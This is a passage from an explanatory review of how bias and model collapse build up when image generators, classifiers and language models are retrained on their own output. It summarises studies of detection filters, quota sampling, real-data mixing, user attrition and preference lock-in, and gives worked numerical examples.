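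These rates show what would happen if a developer deleted every page the detector flagged. The table is based on Visokay and colleagues' estimates of how many pages contain AI text, and on the assumption that the detector catches 72% of them in both cases.

| Out of 1,000 pages | English only | Bilingual |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages before filtering | 328 | 202 |
| AI pages deleted | 236 | 145 |
| Human pages deleted | 30 | 227 |
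| AI share after filtering | 13% | 9% |

The filter works fairly well on English pages, but on bilingual pages it would delete more human writing than AI writing. Using it to reduce one bias could therefore create another by removing the work of people who write in two languages. Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but its developer charges by the word, which would be expensive for billions of pages.

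Developers could instead favour sources with less AI text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about 6% of pages on American .gov and .edu sites, compared with nearly 30% on .com sites. It was also less common on the sites that other important sites link to most (12%) than on the least connected ones (28%). But the least connected sites belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, so favouring well-connected sites would under-represent their writing.

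Ordinary quality filters are not designed to identify who wrote a text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb, a public collection of training text, for pages of computer-generated nonsense that some website owners use to trap AI companies' crawlers. Among 443 million documents, it found one such page, which FineWeb's language filter had rated as English with 98.5% confidence. The study estimates that FineWeb's filters remove 97% of these pages. The filters would presumably remove a much smaller share of fluent AI text, which looks like good writing.

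In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a whole collection of text instead of single pages. The score combines vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then measures how much the collection differs from a sample written before generative AI became widespread. In small tests, the score ranked collections correctly by how much AI text they contained, even when the text came from models it had not been tested on. But the researchers could not show that removing the suspicious parts improved a model, and removing too much risked making it worse.

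None of these methods works on a photo tag. The word "nurse" is the same whether a person or a model chose it, and Open Pangram needs at least 50 words. The only reliable way to tell a person's label from a model's is to record its source at the time it is created. A company can do this for tags its own model produces, but not for photos it collects from elsewhere. Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic certificates that prove a person made something, since detectors may become less reliable as models improve.

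Until such certificates are common, the safest way to get human text is to use text from before 2022. Myakala and colleagues do this for their reference sample, which only has to show what human writing looks like. A model trained only on such text, however, would have no information about later events, and its training data would match people's questions less well each year.

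## Face images generated from earlier generated images

An image generator makes pictures as well as labels, unlike a photo-tagging model, which labels pictures that people took. If the generator's output enters the next training set, both the faces and the labels can drift. Wyllie and colleagues tested this with images of digits and faces, and tried to limit the drift by giving each group an equal share of every training batch.

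Bias in a generator here means the change in a group's share of the generated images. Bias in a classifier means either the *demographic parity difference*, which is the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, or the *equalized odds difference*, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

### Model collapse

Model collapse, in which generative models lose rare cases and then most of their variety, has two causes.

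One reason rare features disappear is chance. Suppose one face in 1,000 has a certain feature, and each generator trains on 1,000 images from the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those images has the feature. If none does, the next generator has no examples of it, and the feature is permanently lost.

The other cause is that a generator may be too simple to represent its training data exactly. It smooths away some detail, and the next generator, trained on its images, loses a little more. In the last stage, the generator blends different kinds of picture into something like their average.

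Collapse is not inevitable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises research up to late 2026, which found that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data that developers keep, and how the size of the training set changes. Replacing old data with each generation's output can have very different results from adding that output to a growing collection, though the same paper notes that even adding is safe only under certain mathematical conditions. Wyllie and colleagues mainly tested replacement.

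### Two chains of models

Wyllie and colleagues first used real data to train a generator, a classifier that assigns labels and a classifier that assigns groups. They then built two kinds of chain.

In the chain of classifiers, the original generator supplies new pictures at every step. The original label classifier labels the pictures for the first model, and each later model trains on labels from its predecessor, so only the labels can drift.

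Each generator in the chain trains on images from the previous generator. A new classifier then trains on each generator's images, labeled by the previous classifier, so both the images and the labels can drift.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (ColoredMNIST) | Five or above | Green digits, 70% with the favourable label, and red digits, 30% |
| House numbers (ColoredSVHN) | Below five | Green and red, with a similar skew |
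| Celebrity photos (CelebA) | "Attractive" | Women (58%) and men (42%) |
| FairFace | Gender | Seven races and two age groups |

The researchers created artificial groups by colouring the digits. For most datasets, they chose the favourable label after seeing which one collapse favoured, so the direction of the bias is not a finding. The generators were variational autoencoders, which tend to produce blurry images.

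### What the chains lost

In the chain of classifiers, accuracy on both sets of digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On house numbers, both fairness gaps grew by about 20 points. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations, and the equalized odds difference rose by about 20 points.

The loop caused only a small part of the loss in accuracy on faces. The original FairFace label classifier, trained on real photos, was 88% accurate. The first classifier in the chain had the same design and used the original's labels, but it trained on generated faces and was only 57% accurate. Poor pictures therefore lowered accuracy by about 31 points before any classifier had trained on labels from an earlier one in the chain, and the loop lowered it by about seven more. On CelebA, accuracy dropped from 82% to near chance in the first generation, so the digits are better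 evidence about repeated retraining.

The chain of generators did more damage. Its images were no longer useful for training a classifier by generation 15 for handwritten digits, by generation 5 for house numbers, and between generations 1 and 5 for both sets of faces. The handwritten digits came to look like an 8, or like all the digits superimposed. Because 8 has the favourable label, that label came to predominate, while the two colours stayed fairly balanced.

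On CelebA, men's share of the generated faces fell from 42% to zero. The faces also drifted towards "unattractive", although slightly more than half of the original photos were labelled "attractive". A group's starting share therefore did not reliably predict whether it would grow or shrink.

If each generator trained on thousands of images, chance alone was very unlikely to remove a group of that size within ten generations, so the generators' errors probably caused most of the loss. Some of the later images may also have shown men who were no longer recognisable. The group classifier was 98% accurate on real photos, but it may have labelled very blurry faces as women by default.

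A collapsed model can look fair. In another version of the digits experiment, Wyllie and colleagues used the original label classifier to label every generation's pictures. The resulting classifiers ended up 10 to 20 points less accurate than the chained ones, but the gaps between groups shrank because these classifiers gave everyone the favourable label. The chained classifiers came to give the favourable label only to the favoured group.

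### Checking a model against its predecessor

A developer who doesn't know about the loop may test each new model on data that the previous model labelled. In the chain of classifiers, models tested this way had nearly 100% accuracy and an equalized odds difference close to zero, even as they got worse on the original test data.

The test measures only the errors added by the latest retraining, because it counts all earlier errors as correct. If each model disagrees with its predecessor on a random 0.5% of images, every test shows 99.5% accuracy. But after 40 retrainings, the model agrees with the original labels on only about 83% of images, even allowing for errors that cancel out.

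Unfairness builds up the same way. On handwritten digits, the equalized odds difference stayed below 6 points on average when Wyllie and colleagues compared each model with its predecessor, but it exceeded 20 points on the original test data. In the chain of generators, comparing each model with its predecessor also made the mix of groups and labels look better than it was.

The remedy is to keep a test set with human labels from before the loop began.

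### Filling each batch by quota

Wyllie and colleagues call their remedy STAR, short for "stratified sampling algorithmic reparation". It is a form of quota sampling that changes each small batch of images on which a model trains:

1. Draw more images than the batch needs. The extra images are the "reparation budget", which was 25% of the batch for three datasets and 33% for house numbers.
2. Use the group classifier to assign each image to a group, and the previous model in the chain of classifiers to assign its label.
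3. Sort the images by group and label. With two groups and two labels, there are four categories.
4. Fill a quarter of the batch from each category, as far as the images allow.
5. Fill any remaining places with randomly chosen images.
6. Train the model on the batch, then repeat.

For handwritten digits, a batch has 256 images, so the algorithm draws 320 and each quota is 64. The table shows what happens if the images have the original mix of groups and labels.

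| Category | Images drawn | Taken for quota | Added at random | Share of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, favourable | 112 | 64 | 16 | 31% |
| Red, unfavourable | 112 | 64 | 16 | 31% |
| Green, unfavourable | 48 | 48 | 0 | 19% |
| Red, favourable | 48 | 48 | 0 | 19% |

The two small categories rise from 15% of the images to 19% of the batch, still short of 25%. Filling their quotas would take about 427 images, or a budget of 67%. The researchers chose a low budget to reflect the resources the intervention requires. They expected the effect to build up, because a model trained on a more balanced batch should give the next generation a more balanced pool.

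### Reparation and equal shares

The "reparation" in the name comes from a 2021 article by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang. Most fairness methods try to equalise accuracy or favourable predictions between groups. *Algorithmic reparation* instead aims to make up for past discrimination, if necessary by giving more to the people harmed by it. It also involves questioning whether the labels in the data were right. In predictive policing, for example, it could mean giving less weight to Black people's records, requiring stronger evidence before a harmful prediction, or abandoning the software.

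STAR simulates only a small part of this. Wyllie and colleagues use equal quotas for convenience and do not claim the quotas are just, because they think no mix of groups can be neutrally or objectively best. They have no real case to study, so they describe their results in terms of fairness rather than justice.

The quotas can also conflict with the original labels. Suppose 70 of 100 green digits and 30 of 100 red digits have the favourable label. The table compares a perfect classifier with two classifiers that make only the errors needed to bring the groups closer together.

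| Favourable predictions, green and red | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 40 points | 0 points | 100% |
| 60 and 40 | 20 points | 14 points | 90% |
| 50 and 50 | 0 points | 29 points | 80% |

Moving down the table adds errors if the original labels are right, but some of those "errors" may be corrections if past discrimination distorted the labels. Digits have correct labels, so this experiment can show the conflict between the measures but not which one a lender or employer should prefer.

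### Where the quotas helped and failed

In the chain of classifiers, STAR reduced both fairness gaps on handwritten digits, house numbers and CelebA, and the results usually varied less between runs. It also improved accuracy on handwritten digits and CelebA, but lowered it on house numbers. On handwritten digits, the equalized odds difference started to rise after generation 15, while the demographic parity difference kept falling.

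In the chain of generators, applying the quotas to the classifiers gave inconsistent results. Applying them to the generators preserved the mix of groups and labels better on all four datasets, but the mix on CelebA remained far from equal. The generated images of house numbers were more balanced, but the classifiers trained on them had larger fairness gaps.

STAR failed on FairFace in both chains because the original generator rarely produced recognisable faces from most of the non-white groups, which left too few images to fill the quotas. Seven races, two age groups and two genders make 28 categories, and each gets about nine places in a batch of 256. If a category makes up 0.5% of the 320 images drawn, the algorithm finds only one or two. Random images fill the other places, and most of them come from common groups.

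The group classifier made this worse. It identified race correctly about 80% of the time for white faces and about 45% for the others, although the real photos were nearly balanced by race. Both the quotas and the measurements of whether they worked therefore relied on group labels that were often wrong.

Wyllie and colleagues also warn that quotas may speed up the collapse of the groups they are meant to protect. If an algorithm selects the same few images of a rare group more often, models have more chances to mislabel them and copy their flaws. This is plausible, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 finding that biased sample selection can accelerate collapse. However, the experiments with STAR did not isolate the effect.

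### Keeping half the data real

Real data made a bigger difference. Wyllie and colleagues repeated the chain of classifiers on handwritten digits, taking half the training images from the original dataset. Accuracy stayed around 93% for 40 generations, and the equalized odds difference was only about 1 to 3 points. STAR reduced the gaps further, but by much less than before because there was less bias left to correct. This fits Taori and Hashimoto's result that fresh human labels limit how far bias can grow.

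The researchers drew the real images in proportion to the previous classifier's predictions for each group, rather than at random, to imitate people leaving a system that serves them badly. In the chain of generators, this reversed the earlier result, and quotas now worked better on the classifiers than on the generators. A more balanced classifier led to a more balanced sample of real images, which protected every group in the next generator.

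A study of medical images suggests that the proportion of real training data affects how much the sex ratio shifts. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a chain of generators on chest X-rays. With only synthetic data, the male share rose from 53% to about 70% in four generations. When half the data was real, it ended at 52.6%.

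Age was harder to preserve. To match the real distribution, patients' ages would have had to shift by an average of 10.3 years with no real data, 10.5 with a quarter real data, 8.6 with half and 7.6 with three quarters. A quarter was apparently too little to help, and even three quarters left most of the distortion.

More synthetic data did not help in a separate comparison, where the male share reached 74.2% whether the training set stayed the same size or grew fivefold. He and colleagues improved image quality with a filter that kept the synthetic images most similar to real ones and favoured unusual real images. When a quarter of the data was real, the filter brought quality close to that of an unfiltered mix of half real and half synthetic images. But they give no figures for its effect on the balance of men and women, so it is unclear whether it also reduced bias.

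### Replacing real pictures in one step

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) found that generated images often did not amplify bias, contrary to their expectation. They took about 2.8 million captioned pictures from the web and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a new picture from each caption. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the real pictures with generated ones and trained a model that matches pictures to text.

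As the share of generated pictures rose, the model's accuracy at finding the right picture for a caption came to differ more between age groups and less between men and women. The difference between people with lighter and darker skin stayed about the same. Half of the tests on this model showed no clear trend.

They also trained two models to write captions. To measure bias, they hid words that directly revealed a person's skin tone and tested how well a classifier could still guess it from the rest of the caption. They then subtracted the score for captions written by people. When all the pictures were generated, the difference rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one model but stayed at 2.2 for the other. Caption quality declined slowly as the share of generated pictures rose to 80%, then fell sharply when it reached 100%.

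Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. The original pictures were already very skewed, with 3,166 lighter-skinned and 318 darker-skinned people in one test set, so equally skewed replacements might change little. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces in pictures of groups, which hid people's age and gender from the next model. Any reduction in bias from blurry faces would probably disappear as generators improve.

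These results don't contradict the collapse that Wyllie and colleagues found, because Chen and colleagues replaced pictures only once and never retrained the generator on its own output. They also kept the original captions, which fixed much of what each picture showed. Their study is good evidence that one round of generated pictures can move bias in either direction, but it cannot show what many rounds would do.

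*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) tested how bias changes when generated images are added to the training data over repeated rounds. It used coloured digits and pictures of objects instead of faces. The change in bias depended on the dataset, the classifier's design and the quality of the generator.

The generator's design and settings can also affect bias within a single generation. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that deeper versions of one type of generator exaggerated CelebA's majority of women. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing how a generator samples its pictures can reduce bias without retraining, much as sampling labels did for the photos of nurses.

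### Balanced pictures from an outside generator

STAR could select only from images the failing generator still produced. A developer can instead use a generator that has learned about the missing group from other data. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with Stable Diffusion in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*. CelebA has far fewer blond men than blond women, so ordinary classifiers often get blond men's hair colour wrong.

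The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures from each group, generated 5,000 new pictures per group and kept the best 75%. They trained a classifier on this balanced set, then adjusted only its last layer on real photos to limit how much of the photos' bias it picked up.

The table shows each classifier's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. The "extreme" columns use training sets in which 99.9% of pictures fit the stereotype. UTKFace is another set of face pictures. The task there was to predict gender, and most females were adults while most males were children. Group-DRO is a standard method that focuses training on the group with the largest errors and uses no generated pictures.

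| Method | CelebA | CelebA, extreme | UTKFace | UTKFace, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group-DRO | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion without tuning | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| Stable Diffusion tuned on clusters within each group | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

Group-DRO did better than generated images when the training data had a reasonable number of real examples from each group, but generated images did much better when a group had almost none. In the extreme CelebA test, the researchers generated images of blond men with a generator tuned on images of blond women. This presumably worked because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on many images of men. Generating images worked less well on UTKFace, where Basu and colleagues found that many of the images for the rare groups were irrelevant or unrealistic.

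The order of training seems to matter. Basu and colleagues got worse results when they mixed real and generated pictures in a single stage. A study by He and colleagues added 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones and found no consistent improvement in diagnosis. By contrast, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) trained a disease classifier on balanced synthetic scans first and then on 585 real ones. It scored 0.52 for the worst-served subgroup, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on all 58,499 real scans scored 0.17.

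Checking that a face dataset is balanced requires accurate group labels. *SynthFaces* (2026) found heavy skews in existing face datasets and built a balanced synthetic one, but it measured the skews with a classifier, whose errors could hide or exaggerate an imbalance. Fairness gains from synthetic faces may also fail to carry over to real images. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that detectors of faked video can learn the quirks of a particular generator, so that the gains disappear on real footage.

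Basu and colleagues tested their classifiers on real photos, but for only one round. If developers later trained the outside generator on pictures like those it had supplied, it could gradually lose the variety that made it useful.

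## Language models fine-tuned on their own answers

A developer can generate extra pictures of a missing group, but has no good substitute for users who have left. Chatbots and writing assistants learn partly from the requests people send them. The developer may fine-tune the next version (continue its training on a smaller set of examples) on those requests and the current version's answers. People who stop sending requests then disappear from the training data, and the model's own writing makes up much of the rest.

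In this section, bias means either that a model serves some groups better than others or that its output leans one way, such as by including more right-leaning news articles than a balanced set would.

### How a group of users shrinks

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe user attrition with one equation per group:

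users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay depends on how well the model serves that group. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups sign up every round, and users leave at a rate equal to the model's error rate for their group. A group with a 10% error rate levels off at 10,000 users, because 1,000 then leave each round, while a group with a 30% error rate levels off at about 3,300. Ordinary training minimises the average error across all users, so the first group counts for about three times as much as the second when the next model is trained.

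Even when two groups start out equal in size and equally well served, the model can come to neglect one of them. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a model chooses a single number for everyone. The ideal number is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and each user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. If the groups are equal, ordinary training chooses 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If A makes up 51% of users, training chooses 0.02. The example assumes that the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), so A's share rises to 51.1% in the next round. A's lead at first grows by about a tenth per round, and the model eventually serves A almost exclusively.

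Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a fair balance is unstable when improving service to one group harms the others enough and users react strongly enough to bad service. In their simulation of a classifier for two groups of equal size, accuracy for one group usually collapsed after about 300 rounds of ordinary training.

### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

A developer could train the model to minimise the error of the worst-served group, but online services often don't know which users belong to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues instead concentrate training on the examples with the highest losses, whoever they come from. The developer sets a threshold η and minimises:

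average of (loss − η)², with losses below η counted as zero

The table compares two hypothetical models with η set at 0.25.

| | Loss for 90 users | Loss for 10 users | Average loss | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.056 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.009 |

Ordinary training selects model A, which has the lower average loss, but the new measure ranks model B higher because model B serves the ten users much better.

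This is a form of *distributionally robust optimisation*, which prepares a model for the worst plausible mix of users. The developer has to guess the smallest group's share of users. If no group is smaller than that, the method puts an upper limit on every group's average loss. If the limit is low enough, no group's share will fall below the guess in later rounds, although Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice. In their simulation, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and it was 75% for a group that made up only 1% of the data.

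The method cannot distinguish a badly served minority from bad data, because spam and wrong labels also have high losses. An attacker could plant examples that look like a minority group. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a simple language model that suggests the next word as a person types. The training data were 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five different proportions. For each mix, they trained one model in the ordinary way and one with their method. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects with a model's help.

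For tweets in African-American English, the share of workers who said they would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%, and median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Both measures fell slightly for the other dialect. Under the attrition equation, that rise in retention would double the size at which the group levels off. But the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect, and they only said whether they would keep using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds from these answers because a live experiment would have cost too much.

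### Ten generations of political news

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model trains on its own text, whereas the autocomplete models trained only on text written by people. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the articles by repeatedly predicting the next 64 tokens, and its versions became the training data for the next model. They used a classifier to label each article's political lean.

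An unbiased model would have written a third of its articles with a right-leaning slant. The share was 53.7% for the first fine-tuned model and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation before levelling off. The centrist share stayed at about a third, so left-leaning articles almost disappeared. In one example, later models turned a critical article about Donald Trump's immigration policy into praise of his character.

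GPT-2 always generated the continuation to which it assigned the highest probability, much like the model that labels every woman a nurse. The study may therefore overstate the bias that would build up if a model sampled its text instead.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tried three remedies. Overfitting, the method that reduced repetition in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, slowed the bias in early generations but not in later ones, and made the text worse. *Preservation* mixed a random 10% of the real articles into every round. *Accumulation* kept all the earlier training data, both real and generated. The right-leaning share in the tenth generation was 41.9% with preservation and 42.7% with accumulation, both well below the first model's share. The similarity makes sense because real articles were by then one of the eleven sets that accumulation had collected, or about 9%, close to the 10% used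 in preservation.

Preservation failed in a second experiment, which started with only centrist articles. The centrist share of the model's output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, even though the text remained coherent. Wang, Wu and colleagues' definition counts this as growing bias, but the model was also getting closer to its human training data, which were 100% centrist. Adding more of those articles was therefore unlikely to make its output more balanced.

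The researchers conclude that bias and model collapse have different causes. They examined 9,216 neurons across 66 versions of GPT-2 and found that changes in 3,243 of them were correlated with changes in bias, and changes in 1,033 with changes in text quality. The two sets shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance if the sets were unrelated. This is consistent with separate causes, but the correlations do not show that any of these neurons produce the bias.

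### Adding a shrinking group

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, trained language models on the models' own answers while one group supplied fewer and fewer of the prompts. They called this shrinking group disadvantaged and the growing group advantaged.

| Task | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Disadvantaged share of prompts |
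|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing news articles | Right-leaning articles | Left-leaning articles | 40% to 22% over 3 rounds |
| Answering requests | Factual questions | Creative writing | 20% to 0% over 5 rounds |
| Solving maths problems | School exam problems | Olympiad problems | 40% to 20% over 5 rounds |

The news task measured the share of right-leaning continuations for 1,000 test articles, half from each side, so an unbiased model would score about 50%. The second task measured how strongly a model preferred non-creative qualities in an answer. The maths task measured the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems.

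### Starting again or tuning the latest model

A developer can train each new version from the original base model or continue training the latest version. Starting from the base model discards any bias in the previous version's weights, so that bias can carry over only through the training data. Continuing from the latest version preserves its knowledge, which is useful if the developer has lost access to older data, but it passes on bias through both the weights and the data.

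Wang, Cai and colleagues compared the two methods on the news task with several models. The table gives the share of right-leaning output for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows results for models trained on human-written continuations instead of their own, with the same fall in the left-leaning share.

| Method | First model | After 3 rounds on own answers | After 3 rounds on human text |
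|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the latest model | 55.9% | 71.4% | 59.8% |
| Retraining from the base model | 55.9% | 64.9% | 60.9% |

Training on the model's own answers rather than human text added 11.6 points of bias when the researchers tuned the latest model and 4.0 points when they retrained from the base model. With 1,000 test articles, each share has a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The difference between the two methods is therefore probably real, but the 4.0-point effect is less certain.

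Retraining from the base model did not protect general ability better than tuning did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.5% with tuning and 56.6% with retraining. The paper's text gives the loss from retraining as about five points, but its table shows a loss of 1.6.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* compares the same two methods on a different bias. A small language model wrote professional biographies and then trained on them for five rounds. In one version, the researchers gave it the first 30 tokens of a human biography to continue. In the other, they gave it three human biographies as examples. They then tested how well each model identified people's professions from real biographies, and scored the gap between men and women.

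| How the model wrote biographies | Gap at the start | After tuning the latest model | After retraining from a fixed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a human opening | 13.2 | 19.4 | 17.9 |
| Following three examples | 13.2 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

When the model continued openings written by humans, fine-tuning the latest version increased the gap more than retraining did, as it had with political bias. The model's recognition of professions also became more stereotyped, improving for female nurses relative to male ones and for male professors relative to female ones.

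Tuning on biographies written from examples seems to have left the gap almost unchanged overall, though the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round before falling. By the end, the model chose the right profession from two options 72% of the time, down from 80%, and its MMLU score had fallen from 42% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. The gap probably narrowed after the second round because the model got worse for everyone.

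### Easy and hard maths

In Wang, Cai and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between easy and hard maths problems also shrank as overall accuracy fell. A model that solves 80% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones has a gap of 40 points. If it loses a quarter of its accuracy on each, it solves 60% and 30%, and the gap falls to 30 points even though it does worse on both. The gap can't exceed the accuracy on easy problems, so it approaches zero as that accuracy does.

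Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute the decline to the poor quality of the models' own solutions. Mathematical ability depends heavily on what a model learned earlier, and training on worse solutions erodes it. Answers to maths problems are also either right or wrong, whereas a news continuation can change slant and still be fluent.

The falling share of hard problems slowed the loss of accuracy in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but sped it up in one with 7 billion. Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to changes in their training data, but two models are too few to establish this.

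### Whether the shrinkage mattered

Wang, Cai and colleagues describe a loop in which a group's share depends on how well the last model served it. In their main experiments, however, they reduced the share on a fixed schedule, so left-leaning prompts would have declined even if the models had answered them perfectly. The study therefore tests what happens when a group leaves, but cannot show whether biased output drives people away.

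One comparison suggests that the shrinkage made little difference to the bias. It used Llama 2 7B, which started with 58.0% right-leaning output.

| Prompts in each round | Left-leaning share of prompts | Right-leaning output after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts every time | Fixed | 70.6% |
| New prompts | Fixed | 74.6% |
| New prompts | Falling | 74.0% |

Bias grew no faster in the shrinking loop than in an ordinary one once both loops had new prompts. The paper reports faster growth in the shrinking loop, but in that comparison the ordinary loop also reused its prompts. When left-leaning articles started at 20% of the data instead of 40%, the final shares were 67.8% with a fixed share and 69.3% with a falling one, a difference within the margin of error. Training on the model's own answers seems to have caused most of the bias, at least over three rounds.

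The paper also describes its starting data inconsistently. The text lists 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, which would make the "advantaged" right-leaning group the smaller one, but a table in the appendix gives that group 3,000. The table is more likely to be correct because it matches the stated 40% starting share for the disadvantaged group. If the text were correct, the model would have leaned right despite seeing more left-leaning articles, and its lean would need another explanation.

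### Choosing the best of several answers

Wang, Cai and colleagues propose filtering the model's answers before it trains on them. For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and the developer scores each one:

score = quality + 3 × match

In the news task, a gibberish detector scores quality from 0 to 1. The match is +1 if the answer is similar enough in meaning to the article's real continuation, and −1 otherwise. The idea is that an answer close to the original will probably keep its political lean. The table shows four hypothetical answers, with a similarity of 0.5 needed for a match.

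| Answer | Quality | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 3.3 |

The filter ranks every answer that matches above every answer that doesn't, so quality only affects the ranking within each group. It selects answer 3, although answer 2 is closer to the original.

The method also takes more answers from the shrinking, disadvantaged group. Suppose 3,900 prompts come from the advantaged group and 1,100 from the disadvantaged group. Under the paper's formula, the developer keeps 2,075 answers from the first group and 2,925 from the second. The model writes seven answers to each of the 1,100 prompts, and the developer keeps the best two or three. This is a kind of quota sampling, like STAR, except that the model can write more answers when a group has too few. The model cannot, however, supply the questions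 that departed users would have asked.

On the news task, this method limited the bias better than accumulation and three simpler filters, whether the researchers retrained or tuned the model. On the creative writing task, it came second to accumulation.

The test's main weakness is that the score relied on human-written continuations. Wang, Cai and colleagues correctly say that their method does not need the labels they use to measure bias, but it does need a human answer for every prompt. A chatbot's developer has no such answer when a user asks something new. A developer who had one could train on it directly, and training on human text kept the bias fairly stable in the experiments. The filter would be more useful if it worked with a score that needed no human answer, such as one from a separately trained model. The framework allows this, but a biased scoring model could add its own bias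 in every round.

### Keeping all the old data

Accumulation is simpler because it requires no scoring. On the news task, it slowed the rise in bias but did not bring bias below its starting level, unlike in the GPT-2 study. On the creative writing task, the results came close to those with real data. Accumulation also slowed the loss of mathematical ability.

Accumulation dilutes the model's answers with the original human data, but the dilution weakens over time. If every round adds as many examples as the original set contained, human data make up half of the training set after one round, a quarter after three and a sixth after five. Accumulation also did better on the longer, five-round task, so the human share cannot be the only factor. The difference may partly reflect how the researchers measured preferences. The original scores for that task all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and they stretched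 this range to fill the whole scale, which makes small changes look large.

A developer has to store and train on a growing collection of data, which becomes expensive for large models. Licences may also expire, and users may ask the developer to delete their data.

### When users choose the answers

In practice, people often do the filtering. They share the pictures they like, rate a chatbot's answers or pick one of two drafts, and the developer trains the next model on their choices.

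Even a slight preference can have a large effect over repeated rounds of retraining. Suppose a model starts out writing equally often in two styles, and users' choices give the first style 10% more weight than the second. Each round multiplies the ratio between the styles by 1.1, so the first style makes up 72% of output after ten rounds and 87% after twenty. If half of each training set is instead fresh human writing, split evenly between the styles, the first style's share settles at about 52%.

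Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add the possibility that users come to like what the model shows them, much as participants in Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment picked up the network's bias. In their setup, users choose from a set of outputs, the developer trains on the choices, and users' preferences then move slightly towards the average output. With no fresh human data, the outcome depends on which kind of output had the early advantage. Once one kind dominates and users come to prefer it, the output and the preference reinforce each other.

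One experiment used an image generator that initially made about 10% of its pictures in each of ten classes. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose to more than 95% of the pictures in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90% of the training pictures were real and balanced across the classes, every class stayed close to 10%, whichever one users had preferred.

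Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data always leads to the same balance. At the settings of the main experiment, the proof applies only when fewer than one picture in ten billion is generated, although the system was stable with one in ten. The proof that an early lead becomes permanent is also narrower than the experiment, because it covers only a kind of output that already dominates. The simulated users began with a strong preference. The experiments show that lock-in is possible, but real users' preferences may be weaker, more varied or slower to change.

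A developer may not need to collect 90% real data. Wei and colleagues used invented costs to look for the cheapest mix that would keep each of four expensive classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) above 8% of the output.

| Real data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Evenly balanced | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
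| Chosen to protect the four classes | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The chosen mix cost about a third less than the balanced mix that also met the target. As with quotas, the developer has to know which groups need protection.

Users' choices make a model's bias worse when the users share that bias and their choices dominate the training data. If users prefer something the model underproduces, their choices can correct the imbalance. Bias could worsen more often if dissatisfied users leave, because those who remain would mostly be people the model already serves well. Wei and colleagues' main analysis gives all users the same preference, so it does not test this effect.

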